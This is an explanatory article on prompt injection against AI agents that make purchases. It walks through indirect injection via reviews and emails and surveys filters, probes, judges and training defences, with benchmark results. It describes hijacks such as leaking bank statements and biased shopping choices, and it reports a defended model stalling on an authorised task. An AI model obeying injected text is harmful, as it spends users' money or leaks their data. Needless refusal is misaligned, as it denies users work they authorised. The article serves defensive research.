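# Prompt-injection filters and AI agents that make transactions

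## Prompt injection and agents that act for a user

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an instruction its user or developer did not give. A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies have trained the models behind products such as ChatGPT to carry out requests in that passage, and have then connected them to outside tools, so a program that answers questions about kettles can also order one from a shop's website. A model that works in steps and uses tools for a user in this way is called an agent. An agent has to read text by strangers to be useful, and some strangers write text intended to influence it.

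In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which a passage submitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and traced the flaw to the way developers built prompts. They wrote an instruction, added the untrusted text to the end and sent both to the model as one string. The flaw resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added a note in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given the models' architecture at the time.

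### The agent loop

Take a shopping agent whose user asks it to buy a kettle for under 40 dollars. It can search shops, open product pages, read reviews and pay with a saved card. Its work follows the loop that Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out for OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The agent's software assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request.
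2. The model continues the prompt with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function. Here it produces a search for kettles.
3. The software runs the search and appends the results to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, which produces another call, perhaps to open a product page and fetch its reviews. That text goes onto the end as well.
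5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user in place of a tool call. For the kettle, one of the last calls before that message is the payment.

Bolin notes that each prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, and a single request can run to hundreds of tool calls. So a review that the agent fetched early on is normally still in the prompt when the model produces the call that charges the card, although the software replaces the conversation with a shorter version when the prompt gets too long.

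### Why the model has no firm boundary

Developers label which parts of a prompt come from the system, the user or a tool, and train the model to give some labels more weight than others. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as trusted and untrusted inputs sharing a single context, with separators between them. But the separators are also text, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to respect them. A database engine handles commands and data separately, whereas in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A token is the unit of text the model predicts.

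Some experimental evidence shows that role labels have little effect on how a model represents text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then tested it on text that was written like a user's message but labelled as tool output. If the label determined the role, the reading would have been close to 100 per cent "tool", but on four models it ranged from about 9 to 20 per cent. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacker succeeded 2 per cent of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70 per cent where it was highest. The method needs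 access to a model's internals, so it can't show directly what happens inside closed commercial models, though nothing about their basic design suggests a different mechanism.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, and suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges, such as the kettle agent's access to the card, on behalf of someone who lacks them.

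### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the kind seen in the early examples, the attacker is the person typing, who tries to get a chatbot to break its developer's rules or print its hidden instructions. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. It describes attacks in which someone other than the user supplies the text, through content the model reads during its task, such as a web page, an email or an app's output. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own.

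The user is the victim of indirect injection, whereas in direct injection the user is the attacker and the developer has the most to lose. An indirect attacker doesn't need access to the agent, since anyone who can list a kettle or post a review of one can put text into the shopping agent's context. Research has also moved toward indirect injection, which was the subject of 20 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025. The other 17 dealt with direct injection.

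The attacker's aim can be modest. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an apartment listing whose hidden text makes an agent recommend it regardless of what the user asked for. It also gives a worse example, in which an email leads an agent to send the user's bank statements to a stranger. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, listed biasing an agent's opinion while it shops among attackers' milder aims in a post that Willison quoted in October 2025. The kettle agent, for example, might choose a 38-dollar kettle that is worse than the 30-dollar one, and the user would probably never find out.

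### Agents that summarise and agents that pay

A transactional agent can commit its user to a purchase, payment, transfer or booking. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* uses the term more narrowly, for systems that make purchases on a person's behalf, and lists examples from OpenAI, Perplexity and Amazon. The think tank reads the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, as probably allowing such an agent to legally bind its user, except where the user had no chance to prevent or correct an error. Banks treat these transactions similarly in practice, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026), and a user who authorised the agent can be liable if it orders the wrong item.

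If an agent reads the same kettle reviews but only writes a summary, an injection can corrupt the summary, and the user may then buy a bad kettle, but the user still makes the purchase. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, published by the browser company Brave in June 2026, draws this contrast from two products that Brave attacked. An injection could make Cotypist, a typing assistant, suggest false text or expose a password on screen, but the user had to press a key to accept anything. Mozilla's Tabstack, which browses the web for other software, sent the conversation history to an outside server.

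Brave had asked Tabstack to summarise a web page. The request was harmless, and the damage came from the tools the agent had while carrying it out. Whether an agent "only summarises" therefore depends on which functions it can call, whatever the user has asked for. For the worst case, David C likewise assumes that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) turns this into a method, using source-sink analysis from older security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the kettle agent, the sources are search results, product descriptions and reviews. The sinks are the payment tool, the delivery address, and any link or form through which the agent can send data out. The attack therefore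 fails against an agent that can pay but reads only its user's own notes, and against a summariser that reads strangers' text but has no other tools.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to fool the worker sometimes, so a separate system caps how much each customer can get back. The company argues that agents need similar limits because screening incoming text amounts to detecting lies, often without the necessary context.

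The framing is useful, but it rarely gives a clear answer, because most of the web is a source and a browser is a sink even without a saved card, so few useful agents lack either. OpenAI reports that attacks on ChatGPT mostly try to extract information from a conversation, so money is not the usual target so far, at least in the attacks this one company sees. It also reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses.

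### Three places for a defence

Defenses can act at three points in the loop. A text filter inspects untrusted content before the software appends it to the prompt, and can pass, alter, block or escalate it. Training can make the model less likely to follow an instruction that arrives in a review. An action check inspects the proposed tool call and allows it, refuses it or asks the user. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's agent already pauses for confirmation before it completes a purchase.

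Wang and colleagues sort 41 defence papers in much the same way, into 18 that work on text, 7 on the model and 16 on execution. Their text group includes more than filters. Seven of its papers mark or reword the prompt to help the model distinguish data from instructions, which is more like training than filtering.

The information available to a defense depends on where it is placed. A filter that receives a kettle review often has only the review's wording, so it has to classify a sentence as an attack or not without information about what the agent will do next. An action check has the item, price, payee and delivery address, and can compare them with a request for a kettle under 40 dollars. It would catch a 400-dollar order without access to any reviews, but it would have much more trouble with a 38-dollar kettle that an injected review had promoted, because that purchase fits the user's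 request.

### Counting the errors

A filter usually gives each piece of text a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. A stricter filter sets the threshold to act on weaker evidence, so it misses fewer attacks but produces more false positives, which are harmless items it treats as attacks. Average accuracy is not enough to judge a filter. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless text from how well it decides what to block, because a detector with respectable overall scores may still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable.

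Suppose a filter screens 100,000 product pages and reviews, of which 100 contain an injection. Invented but plausible counts might look like this:

| Outcome | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Injection stopped | 90 | 97 |
| Injection missed | 10 | 3 |
| Harmless text stopped (false positive) | 999 | 4,995 |
| Harmless text passed | 98,901 | 94,905 |

The looser setting has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but only about 8 per cent of its alarms are real attacks because harmless text is so much more common. At the stricter setting, about 2 per cent of alarms are real attacks. The stricter setting stops seven more attacks than the looser one, but it also blocks 3,996 more harmless pages and reviews.

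Real detectors also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested two detectors that ranked attacks above harmless text almost perfectly. With nine harmless items for every attack, 89 per cent of the better detector's alarms were correct, but this fell to 7 per cent with 999 harmless items for every attack, a ratio the benchmark treats as realistic. The other detector's share fell from 81 per cent to under 4 per cent.

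False positives also add up over a task. If the kettle agent reads 30 items and the filter wrongly flags each one with an independent probability of 1 per cent, about a quarter of harmless shopping tasks will have at least one false alarm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports both the share of outputs flagged and the share of tasks with at least one flagged output for one of its harmless test sets. The task figure is probably closer to what a user would notice.

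The usual measure of attacks is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios after a stated number of attempts, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The number of attempts matters a great deal, because an attacker whose injection works 2 per cent of the time has roughly a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries. A rate measured on a fixed list of attacks also may not hold for an adaptive attack, one revised with knowledge of the defence.

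An injection that gets past the filter can still fail. Of the ten that got through at the looser threshold, the model might follow two, and an action check might block one of the resulting purchases. Evaluating the filter alone would therefore overstate the risk to the user's card.

A model with a low attack success rate can still ignore text that its task needs. One reviewer might write "don't buy the large one, get the one-litre version", which is phrased as an order but is exactly what a shopper wants to know. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, point out that a model gets the same security score whether it ignores such a sentence or uses it properly as information. They use the term "fidelity" for how far a defended model keeps and uses the content its task needs. The right treatment depends on the task, since a translator must render an instruction-like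 sentence in full while a summariser may sometimes leave it out. Hermon and colleagues argue that the best setting depends on how much harm a hijack does compared with losing a piece of text. For the kettle agent, a hijack could mean a charge on the card and a lost review only a slightly worse kettle, which seems to favour a strict filter. But the harm from a hijack also depends on whether anything checks the payment before it goes through.

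## Filters that screen text before the agent reads it

Suppose the kettle agent opens a page of reviews. Before adding the page to the prompt, the agent's software sends it to a text filter, which returns a score. If the score is on the safe side of the threshold, the software adds the page unchanged. Otherwise it can remove the suspect sentence, replace the whole page with a notice, or send the page to a slower check or a person. How the software handles flagged text matters to the user about as much as how the filter scores it, because discarding a whole page of reviews also discards the honest ones.

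Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on their own benchmark and found the text filters efficient but unreliable against more sophisticated attacks. None of the eight combined trustworthy results, a useful agent and a short delay. The designs below give up different parts of that combination.

### Prompt Guard 2 at work

Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that Meta releases for developers to run themselves. The larger version has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the models behind most agents have billions. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it takes up to 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words, and labels them benign or malicious. The label is based on a score between 0 and 1. In examples from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and an overt attack scores 1.000.

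Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. A 3,000-token review page therefore needs six scans, each of which could produce a false positive. Each scan takes about 92 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A smaller version of the filter, with 22 million parameters, takes about 19 milliseconds.

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) used the larger version of the classifier to screen tool responses for two open models, as a comparison for their own training method. The classifier received only each new tool response, without the user's request or anything the agent had read earlier. When the safety score fell below 0.5, the software replaced the entire response with a one-line notice that the data had been omitted because of an injection. The agent received all other responses unaltered.

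AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat tool Slack, and plants injections in what the tools return. With Google's Gemma 4 12B as the agent, the filter cut the attack success rate from 39.5 to 16.1 per cent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 84.5 per cent of harmless tasks with or without the filter. Under attack, however, the filter reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed from 64.0 to 42.9 per cent, probably because it removed data the task needed along with the injection. On a shop's website, a rival seller who posts one review containing an injection could get every honest review on the page removed, even if the agent would have ignored the injection.

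Prompt Guard 2 also defines an attack narrowly. Text counts as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow an instruction by accident, but Meta dropped that label because it was too broad to be useful.

Dhouib and colleagues' results on InjecAgent, another benchmark, show the effect of that choice. Basic attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time without the filter and 24.7 per cent with it. On the enhanced set, where the attacks are more overt, the filter cut the success rate from 33.7 to 0.2 per cent.

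### Small trained classifiers

The simplest filters are lists of patterns that match phrases common in known attacks. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested prompt-shield, an open-source detector, with only its pattern rules running. Across three benchmarks, the rules caught about 92 per cent of explicit attempts to override instructions, but only 35 to 45 per cent of subtler indirect injections. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, so it handles unlisted wording better. It takes only text as input and returns only a label and a score, usually in a fraction of a second.

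The security company Protect AI publishes a classifier of this kind. Meta compared it with Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo, setting each filter's threshold so that the agent lost 3 per cent of its usefulness. Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2 per cent of attacks and Protect AI's classifier 22.2 per cent. Comparing filters at the same loss of usefulness is the right approach, although Meta makes Prompt Guard 2. In Dhouib and colleagues' test on Gemma, Prompt Guard 2 removed about 59 per cent of successful attacks. That test used a different set-up from Meta's, and its threshold of 0.5 did not reduce Gemma's performance on harmless tasks, so Dhouib and colleagues could probably have used a stricter threshold.

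Developers often summarise a classifier's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Two filters with almost the same AUROC can perform very differently at a practical threshold. On Meta's private test of jailbreaks (typed prompts that try to defeat a model's safety training), the first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 and the second 0.998. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the first caught 21.2 per cent of the attacks and the second caught 97.5 per cent. Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective. These results do not measure detection in web pages or tool outputs.

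Some words are so common in attacks that classifiers learn during training to flag them even in harmless sentences. Li, Liu, Zhang and Xiao trained PIGuard to rely less on such words. They also released NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts that others can use to test for the same fault.

PIGuard's correction doesn't seem to work for every kind of content. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared PIGuard with several other filters. On AgentDojo, PIGuard cut the attack success rate from 22 to 6 per cent and lowered completion of harmless tasks by only two percentage points. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, it lowered completion of harmless tasks from 99 to 8 per cent, which would make a shopping agent useless.

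Perplexity built BrowseSafe for its browser agent and trained it on the HTML of web pages, because their menus, buttons and markup look nothing like the prose in most training sets. Like the other classifiers, it takes a page and returns a verdict. The specialisation probably helps less with an email or a list of bank transactions.

Long documents are also hard to screen. Wang, Zou and colleagues had a small Qwen model summarise long government reports that contained an injection, and the attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time whether or not a version of Prompt Guard screened the reports first. A classifier with a 512-token window has to find a short injection in one of a long report's many segments.

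### Language models as judges

A developer can also give the untrusted content to a general language model and ask whether it contains an injection. This model can take more input than a small classifier does, including the user's request and a written definition of an attack, and it can explain its verdict. gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI, applies a policy that the developer writes. When Wang, Zou and colleagues adapted it to prompt injection, it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 22 to 7 per cent without reducing performance on harmless tasks.

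AgentWatcher, the researchers' own system, first looks for the text that led to a particular action, then has a model judge that text using explicit rules. For example, an agent might have read 30 reviews and now propose to pay for a 38-dollar kettle. One language model processes the request, the reviews and the proposed payment. The software measures the model's attention, which is the weight it places on each token in the reviews when it computes the tokens of the payment. The software keeps the three passages with the highest peaks in attention, each about 210 tokens long. A second model, which the researchers trained on 20,000 examples, receives those passages with the request, the payment and the rules. It writes a short reason, answers yes or no to whether the passages contain an injection, and copies out the suspected injection. If the answer is yes, the system can halt the agent and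 warn the user.

The rules can distinguish an attack from an instruction that the task needs, which a filter can't do from wording alone. Users can also add their own rules. Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest one that treats content from a source named in the request as harmless, so requests in Alice's email raise no alarm if the user told the agent to read it. That rule would be unsafe for the kettle agent, because its user asked it to read the reviews and the rule would treat any attack in them as harmless.

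On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 22 to 1 per cent, while harmless-task completion fell from 73 to 71 per cent. Each check took 8.2 seconds on an A100. If the kettle agent made 30 tool calls and waited for a check on each, it would take about four minutes longer. The researchers therefore recommend running the check only on a list of risky actions, which for this agent would be the payment and perhaps a change of delivery address.

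AgentWatcher needs the proposed action as input, so it runs after the agent has read the text. It can stop the purchase but can't keep an injected review out of the prompt, and in that respect it is close to an action check. Like the agent, all judges are also language models reading text that an attacker may have written, so they share its basic flaw.

### Removing only the suspect text

A sanitiser tries to delete the injection and keep the rest of the content. If one of 30 reviews contains an injection, the agent should still get the other 29.

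DataFilter uses a fine-tuned language model that takes the user's request and the untrusted text, then rewrites the text without the injection. CommandSans uses a classifier to identify the tokens that belong to instructions meant for an AI system, then deletes those tokens. PromptArmor prompts an ordinary language model to find the injection, then removes it.

A classifier can label all the tokens on a page in one pass, whereas a model that rewrites the page has to generate it token by token, so its delay grows with the length of the page. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes into text that was never suspect, such as a price or a model number.

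In Wang, Zou and colleagues' tests, PromptArmor fully preserved the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo but reduced attack success only from 22 to 14 per cent. On the long government reports, attacks succeeded 85 per cent of the time with PromptArmor and 86 per cent without it. PromptArmor relies on a general model to spot the injection, so its results are a poor guide to DataFilter or CommandSans, whose models are trained for the task.

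A sanitiser's false positives remove less text than those of a filter that replaces whole pages, but they are harder to notice. A review might lose its only useful sentence, such as "don't buy the large one, get the one-litre version". If a notice replaces the whole page, the agent can look for the information elsewhere, but after a silent deletion it has no sign that anything is missing.

### Watching for a change in behaviour

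Some filters test how the content affects a model's behavior. In known-answer detection, the software gives a separate model an instruction with a known correct response, such as repeating a random code, followed by the untrusted text. If the model returns the code, the text probably has not interfered. Otherwise, the software flags the text.

DataSentinel fine-tunes the model used for this test. It sets up the training as a game between an attacker and a defender, so that the model is trained on attacks designed to evade it. It takes the untrusted text as input and returns a single yes or no for the whole text. Each item requires an extra run of a language model, which is slower than a small classifier but avoids the long reasoning of a judge like AgentWatcher.

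DataSentinel's test seems to sometimes flag long content as an attack when it is harmless, since a model may fail to repeat a code after reading several thousand words of ordinary text. In Wang, Zou and colleagues' comparison, a model found the right passage in a long document every time without a filter, but only 8 per cent of the time with DataSentinel. Completion of harmless tasks on WASP fell from 99 to 42 per cent.

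MELON checks the agent's tool calls by running the agent's model on the content twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral task instead. If both runs produce the same tool call, the content probably caused it, since the second run didn't include the user's request. A payment is therefore suspicious if it appears in both runs, but not if it appears only in the run with the user's request.

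The extra run roughly doubles the model's computation at each step. The comparison can also miss an injection that changes the agent's opinion without causing a particular call. If a false review makes the agent prefer the worse kettle, the purchase still depends on the user's request to buy one and may appear only in the normal run. The filter can also wrongly flag legitimate calls when a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in a document, because the document then causes the same calls in both runs.

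### Probes on the agent's own activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes the list at every layer. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Ye and colleagues used a similar classifier to measure role confusion.

A probe adds very little delay because the agent's model computes the activations anyway. It requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model from another company cannot use one. The probe produces its score after the model has processed the content but before the model produces its next tool call, so it filters what the agent does with the text more than what the agent reads.

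*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. Dong and colleagues had earlier measured an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 for probes on multi-step agents. In October, Kale and Vishwanath examined what such scores measure.

The standard evaluation takes all its examples from runs that contain an injection. The positive examples are moments when the agent has just read the injected text, and the negative examples are other moments in the same runs. Injections in AgentDojo tend to arrive at predictable points and to make a tool's output longer, so a classifier can score well by learning when injections usually arrive.

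To test how well conversation statistics alone could detect injections, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven of them. Four described the position in the conversation, such as the number of tool outputs so far, and three described the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. The classifier had no access to the activations or the words, but it still reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Probes they trained by the standard method on six open models scored 0.97 to 1.00. A high score in this evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned to recognise an injection.

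The probes had still learned something about injections. Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection, which removed position as a clue. The AUROC of the conversation statistics dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75, while the standard probes kept a median of 0.87. The probes still ranked attacks above harmless moments fairly well, but the default threshold of 0.5 was too low, so they flagged 80 per cent of the harmless moments.

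The researchers then added harmless examples that matched the attacks in position or formatting, and trained a new set of probes. The table shows the median share that each set of probes flagged across the six models, in applications that appeared in training and in new ones.

| What the agent had just read | Standard, familiar applications | Matched examples, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Matched examples, new applications |
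|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same content without the injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text (should be flagged) | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The new probes used a slightly different classifier, but most of the improvement came from the data. The new classifier, when trained on the old examples, still flagged 59 per cent of the harmless moments in familiar applications.

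The last row shows that the retrained probes missed 42 per cent of plain-text attacks at the default threshold in applications that were new to them. This is less alarming than it looks, because for four of the six models the attacks the probe missed succeeded far less often than the ones it caught. The good results in familiar applications may be partly due to AgentDojo reusing one attacker account in each application, which a probe could learn to recognise. None of the tests included an attacker who knew about the probe.

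Text classifiers can have the same problem as probes. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on only the words of the latest tool output. With the standard examples, it flagged 81 per cent of the harmless notices formatted like attacks, but with the matched examples it flagged 4 per cent. Anyone choosing a text filter by its published score would benefit from checking which harmless texts the test included.

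### Two-stage filtering

A false positive does less harm if the software sends flagged text for a second check instead of blocking it. In a two-stage design, a fast filter such as a probe or a small classifier screens every tool output and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower check, often a second language model that reads the conversation. If the slower check clears the page of kettle reviews, the agent receives it intact and the user loses only a little time.

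Kale and Vishwanath estimate the computing time this takes for a million tool outputs, of which 1 per cent contain attacks. They assume each slow check takes one second, in line with examples others have reported. At the default threshold, the standard probe sends a median of 315,000 outputs to the slow check, which takes about 88 hours to process them. The probe with matched examples sends 74,000, which take about 21 hours. Only 10,000 outputs contain an attack, so at least 96 per cent of the standard probe's escalations are false alarms.

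At those rates, an agent that reads 30 items while shopping for a kettle would wait through nine or ten slow checks with the standard probe and about two with the other. For one user, that difference is modest unless the judge is slow. If each check took as long as AgentWatcher's 8.2 seconds, the nine or ten checks would add well over a minute.

A developer can reduce the number of checks by moving the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath tried a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of normal outputs in the applications used for training. In familiar applications, the probe with matched examples flagged 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the standard probe flagged 79 per cent with about the same number of checks. In new applications, which probe did better depended on how they set the threshold. When they set it using the new application's traffic, the standard probe flagged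 87 per cent and the probe with matched examples flagged 74 per cent.

These figures hold only if the second check catches every attack it receives, so they are upper limits for the whole system. If the first filter scores an attack as safe, the text goes straight to the agent and the second check never sees it. The first filter therefore has to be strict enough to catch most attacks, and the slower second check has to be accurate enough to clear most of the harmless text flagged along with them.

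### What a commercial filter covers by default

A product's filter doesn't necessarily screen web pages and tool outputs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to language models through a service called Bedrock and offers a set of filters for it called Guardrails. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as user prompts, which covers direct injection but leaves out indirect injection. Developers can set the filter to block attacks or only report them, and can set its strength to None, Low, Medium or High.

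The names Low, Medium and High refer to the strength of the filter, not the confidence it requires. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that, for the harmful-content categories, Guardrails assigns a confidence level to its rating of content as harmful. Low strength blocks only content rated harmful with high confidence. Medium also blocks medium-confidence content, and High adds low-confidence content.

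What a guardrail checks depends on how the developer connects the model. With Bedrock's Converse interface, a guardrail in the standard configuration checks the input prompts, the system prompt and the text of the model's responses. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, it doesn't check tool results, tool definitions or the details that the model fills in when it calls a tool. If a kettle agent had the filter on High, the filter would check the user's request for attacks but not the reviews or the payment details. With the InvokeModel interface, the filter looks for prompt attacks only if the developer marks the user's input with tags.

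Developers can close the gap with extra code. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* shows how to run a guardrail on each tool's output and replace anything it flags with a block message, as Dhouib and colleagues did. The code can also check what the agent sends to a tool and cancel the call. Each tool can have its own guardrail, so a developer could apply a strict one to web searches and a looser one to the shop's internal stock records.

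AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that gives developers finer control by returning a numeric score and taking no action. Developers choose the threshold and decide whether to block, retry or escalate, so the service would suit the first stage of the two-stage design.

In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced a more central option, in which Guardrails check the inputs of an agent's tool calls and the outputs of its authorised actions at the gateway those calls pass through. The need for this was apparently common. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* warns developers against checking user input rigorously but doing little to check tool outputs, because this leaves the most commonly targeted routes unprotected.

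## Training and prompting the model to ignore injected instructions

If a review containing injected instructions gets past the filter, the next defence is the model's ability to ignore them. A developer can improve that ability by changing how the software lays out the prompt, which works with any model, or by training the model, which requires access to its parameters.

### Marking the text and repeating the request

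Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the rest of the prompt. The simplest version puts a delimiter at each end of the text. On a long page of reviews, most words are far from either delimiter, so another version inserts a special character between words to mark the text throughout. A third version encodes the whole text so that it looks nothing like an instruction, but this requires a model that can decode it accurately. In each version, the standing instructions describe the mark and tell the model not to follow instructions in marked text.

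Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The last text in the kettle agent's prompt before its next tool call is then the request for a kettle under 40 dollars, not a stranger's review.

Both techniques add only a few tokens, but their results vary a lot between models. Dhouib and colleagues tried them on AgentDojo with three open models. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 5.8 to 0.9 per cent on Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed it on Nemotron, and raised it from 39.5 to 43.9 per cent on Gemma. Qwen was already the most resistant of the three without spotlighting, and it may be better at applying a rule about marked text.

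Repeating the request helped all three models slightly on AgentDojo. The attack success rate fell from 39.5 to 34.1 per cent on Gemma, from 11.7 to 6.3 on Nemotron and from 5.8 to 3.8 on Qwen. But repeating the request also lowered Gemma's score from 57 to 33 per cent on BFCL, which tests tool use over several turns without attacks. A model halfway through a task may mistake the repeated request for a new one.

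### StruQ's separate channels

Prompting depends on what the model has already learned about marks and labels. StruQ (Chen, Piet, Sitawarin and Wagner, 2024) instead trains the model on the marks. Its name is short for "structured queries", and its design borrows from the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection.

The software puts the instruction in one channel and the data in another, with reserved tokens between them. It strips those tokens from all incoming data so that an attacker can't forge a boundary. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples in this format. In some examples, the data contains an extra instruction, and the target answer follows only the instruction in the instruction channel. If the request is to summarise kettle reviews, the target is a summary of the reviews even when one of them contains an instruction to do something else.

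The comparison with databases is imperfect because StruQ's model still processes both channels as one sequence of tokens. Stripping the reserved tokens reliably stops an attacker from forging the boundary between the channels, but the training only makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in the data.

### SecAlign's preference pairs

StruQ trains the model only on good answers. SecAlign, which Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues published in 2025, adds a bad answer to each example. The prompt contains an injected instruction, the preferred answer responds to the user's request, and the rejected answer responds to the injected instruction.

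The training method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original and minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [gain(preferred) − gain(rejected)] )

The gain of an answer is the increase in its log-probability since training began, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the difference between the two gains. The loss falls as this difference grows. Training can increase the difference by making the rejected answer very unlikely, and the formula doesn't directly keep the model's behaviour steady on prompts that contain no attack.

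A later version, SecAlign++, takes its preferred answers from the original model's output. In Dhouib and colleagues' test, SecAlign++ cut the attack success rate on Gemma from 39.5 to 1.1 per cent, a much larger reduction than either prompting technique or Prompt Guard 2 achieved. The share of harmless tasks that Gemma completed also fell, from 84.5 to 77.3 per cent.

Longer training can make the model more resistant to injected instructions but much less capable. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled SecAlign++'s training steps on Nemotron, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 4.0 to 0.7 per cent, but the model's score on a set of short Python problems fell from 64.6 to 13.4 per cent. A developer who compared the two versions only on attack success would choose the one that is much worse at programming.

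They also found a subtler fault in models trained by SecAlign++ and by ordinary fine-tuning. In one example, the user authorised a password change and told the agent to complete it without further help. The original model retrieved a verification code with its tools and finished the job, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code. Training had repeatedly penalised the model for following directions in tool outputs and had given it little reward for acting on legitimate ones, so it had probably learned to avoid both kinds. An agent buying a kettle might search and compare well with this fault, then stall when the shop's checkout requires a code from the user's email.

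### RAISED and self-distillation

RAISED, Dhouib and colleagues' own method from 2026, trains the model to behave with an injection in the prompt as the original model behaves without one. It starts with a frozen copy of the model, which generates the training data in separate steps:

1. The model invents a small working environment, with a set of tools, a user request and a program that checks whether the request succeeded. The researchers steer it toward tasks that require acting on legitimate guidance in a tool's output.
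2. The model attempts the task, and the software records its probabilities for the next token at each point.
3. The model writes injections and places them in some of the tool outputs. It doesn't receive the user's request at this step, much like an attacker who posts a review without knowing who will read it.

A second copy, the student, then trains on the same tasks with and without the injections. In both cases, it learns to match the probabilities recorded from the frozen copy on the clean version. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the recorded ones and is zero when they match. The clean examples keep the student close to the original model, and the injected examples train it to respond as if the injection were absent. Because the legitimate guidance appears in both versions, the training does not teach the student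 to avoid it.

The table gives results on AgentDojo. "Tasks" is the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Measure | No defence | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 12B | Attack success | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| | Tasks | 84.5% | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Attack success | 11.7% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
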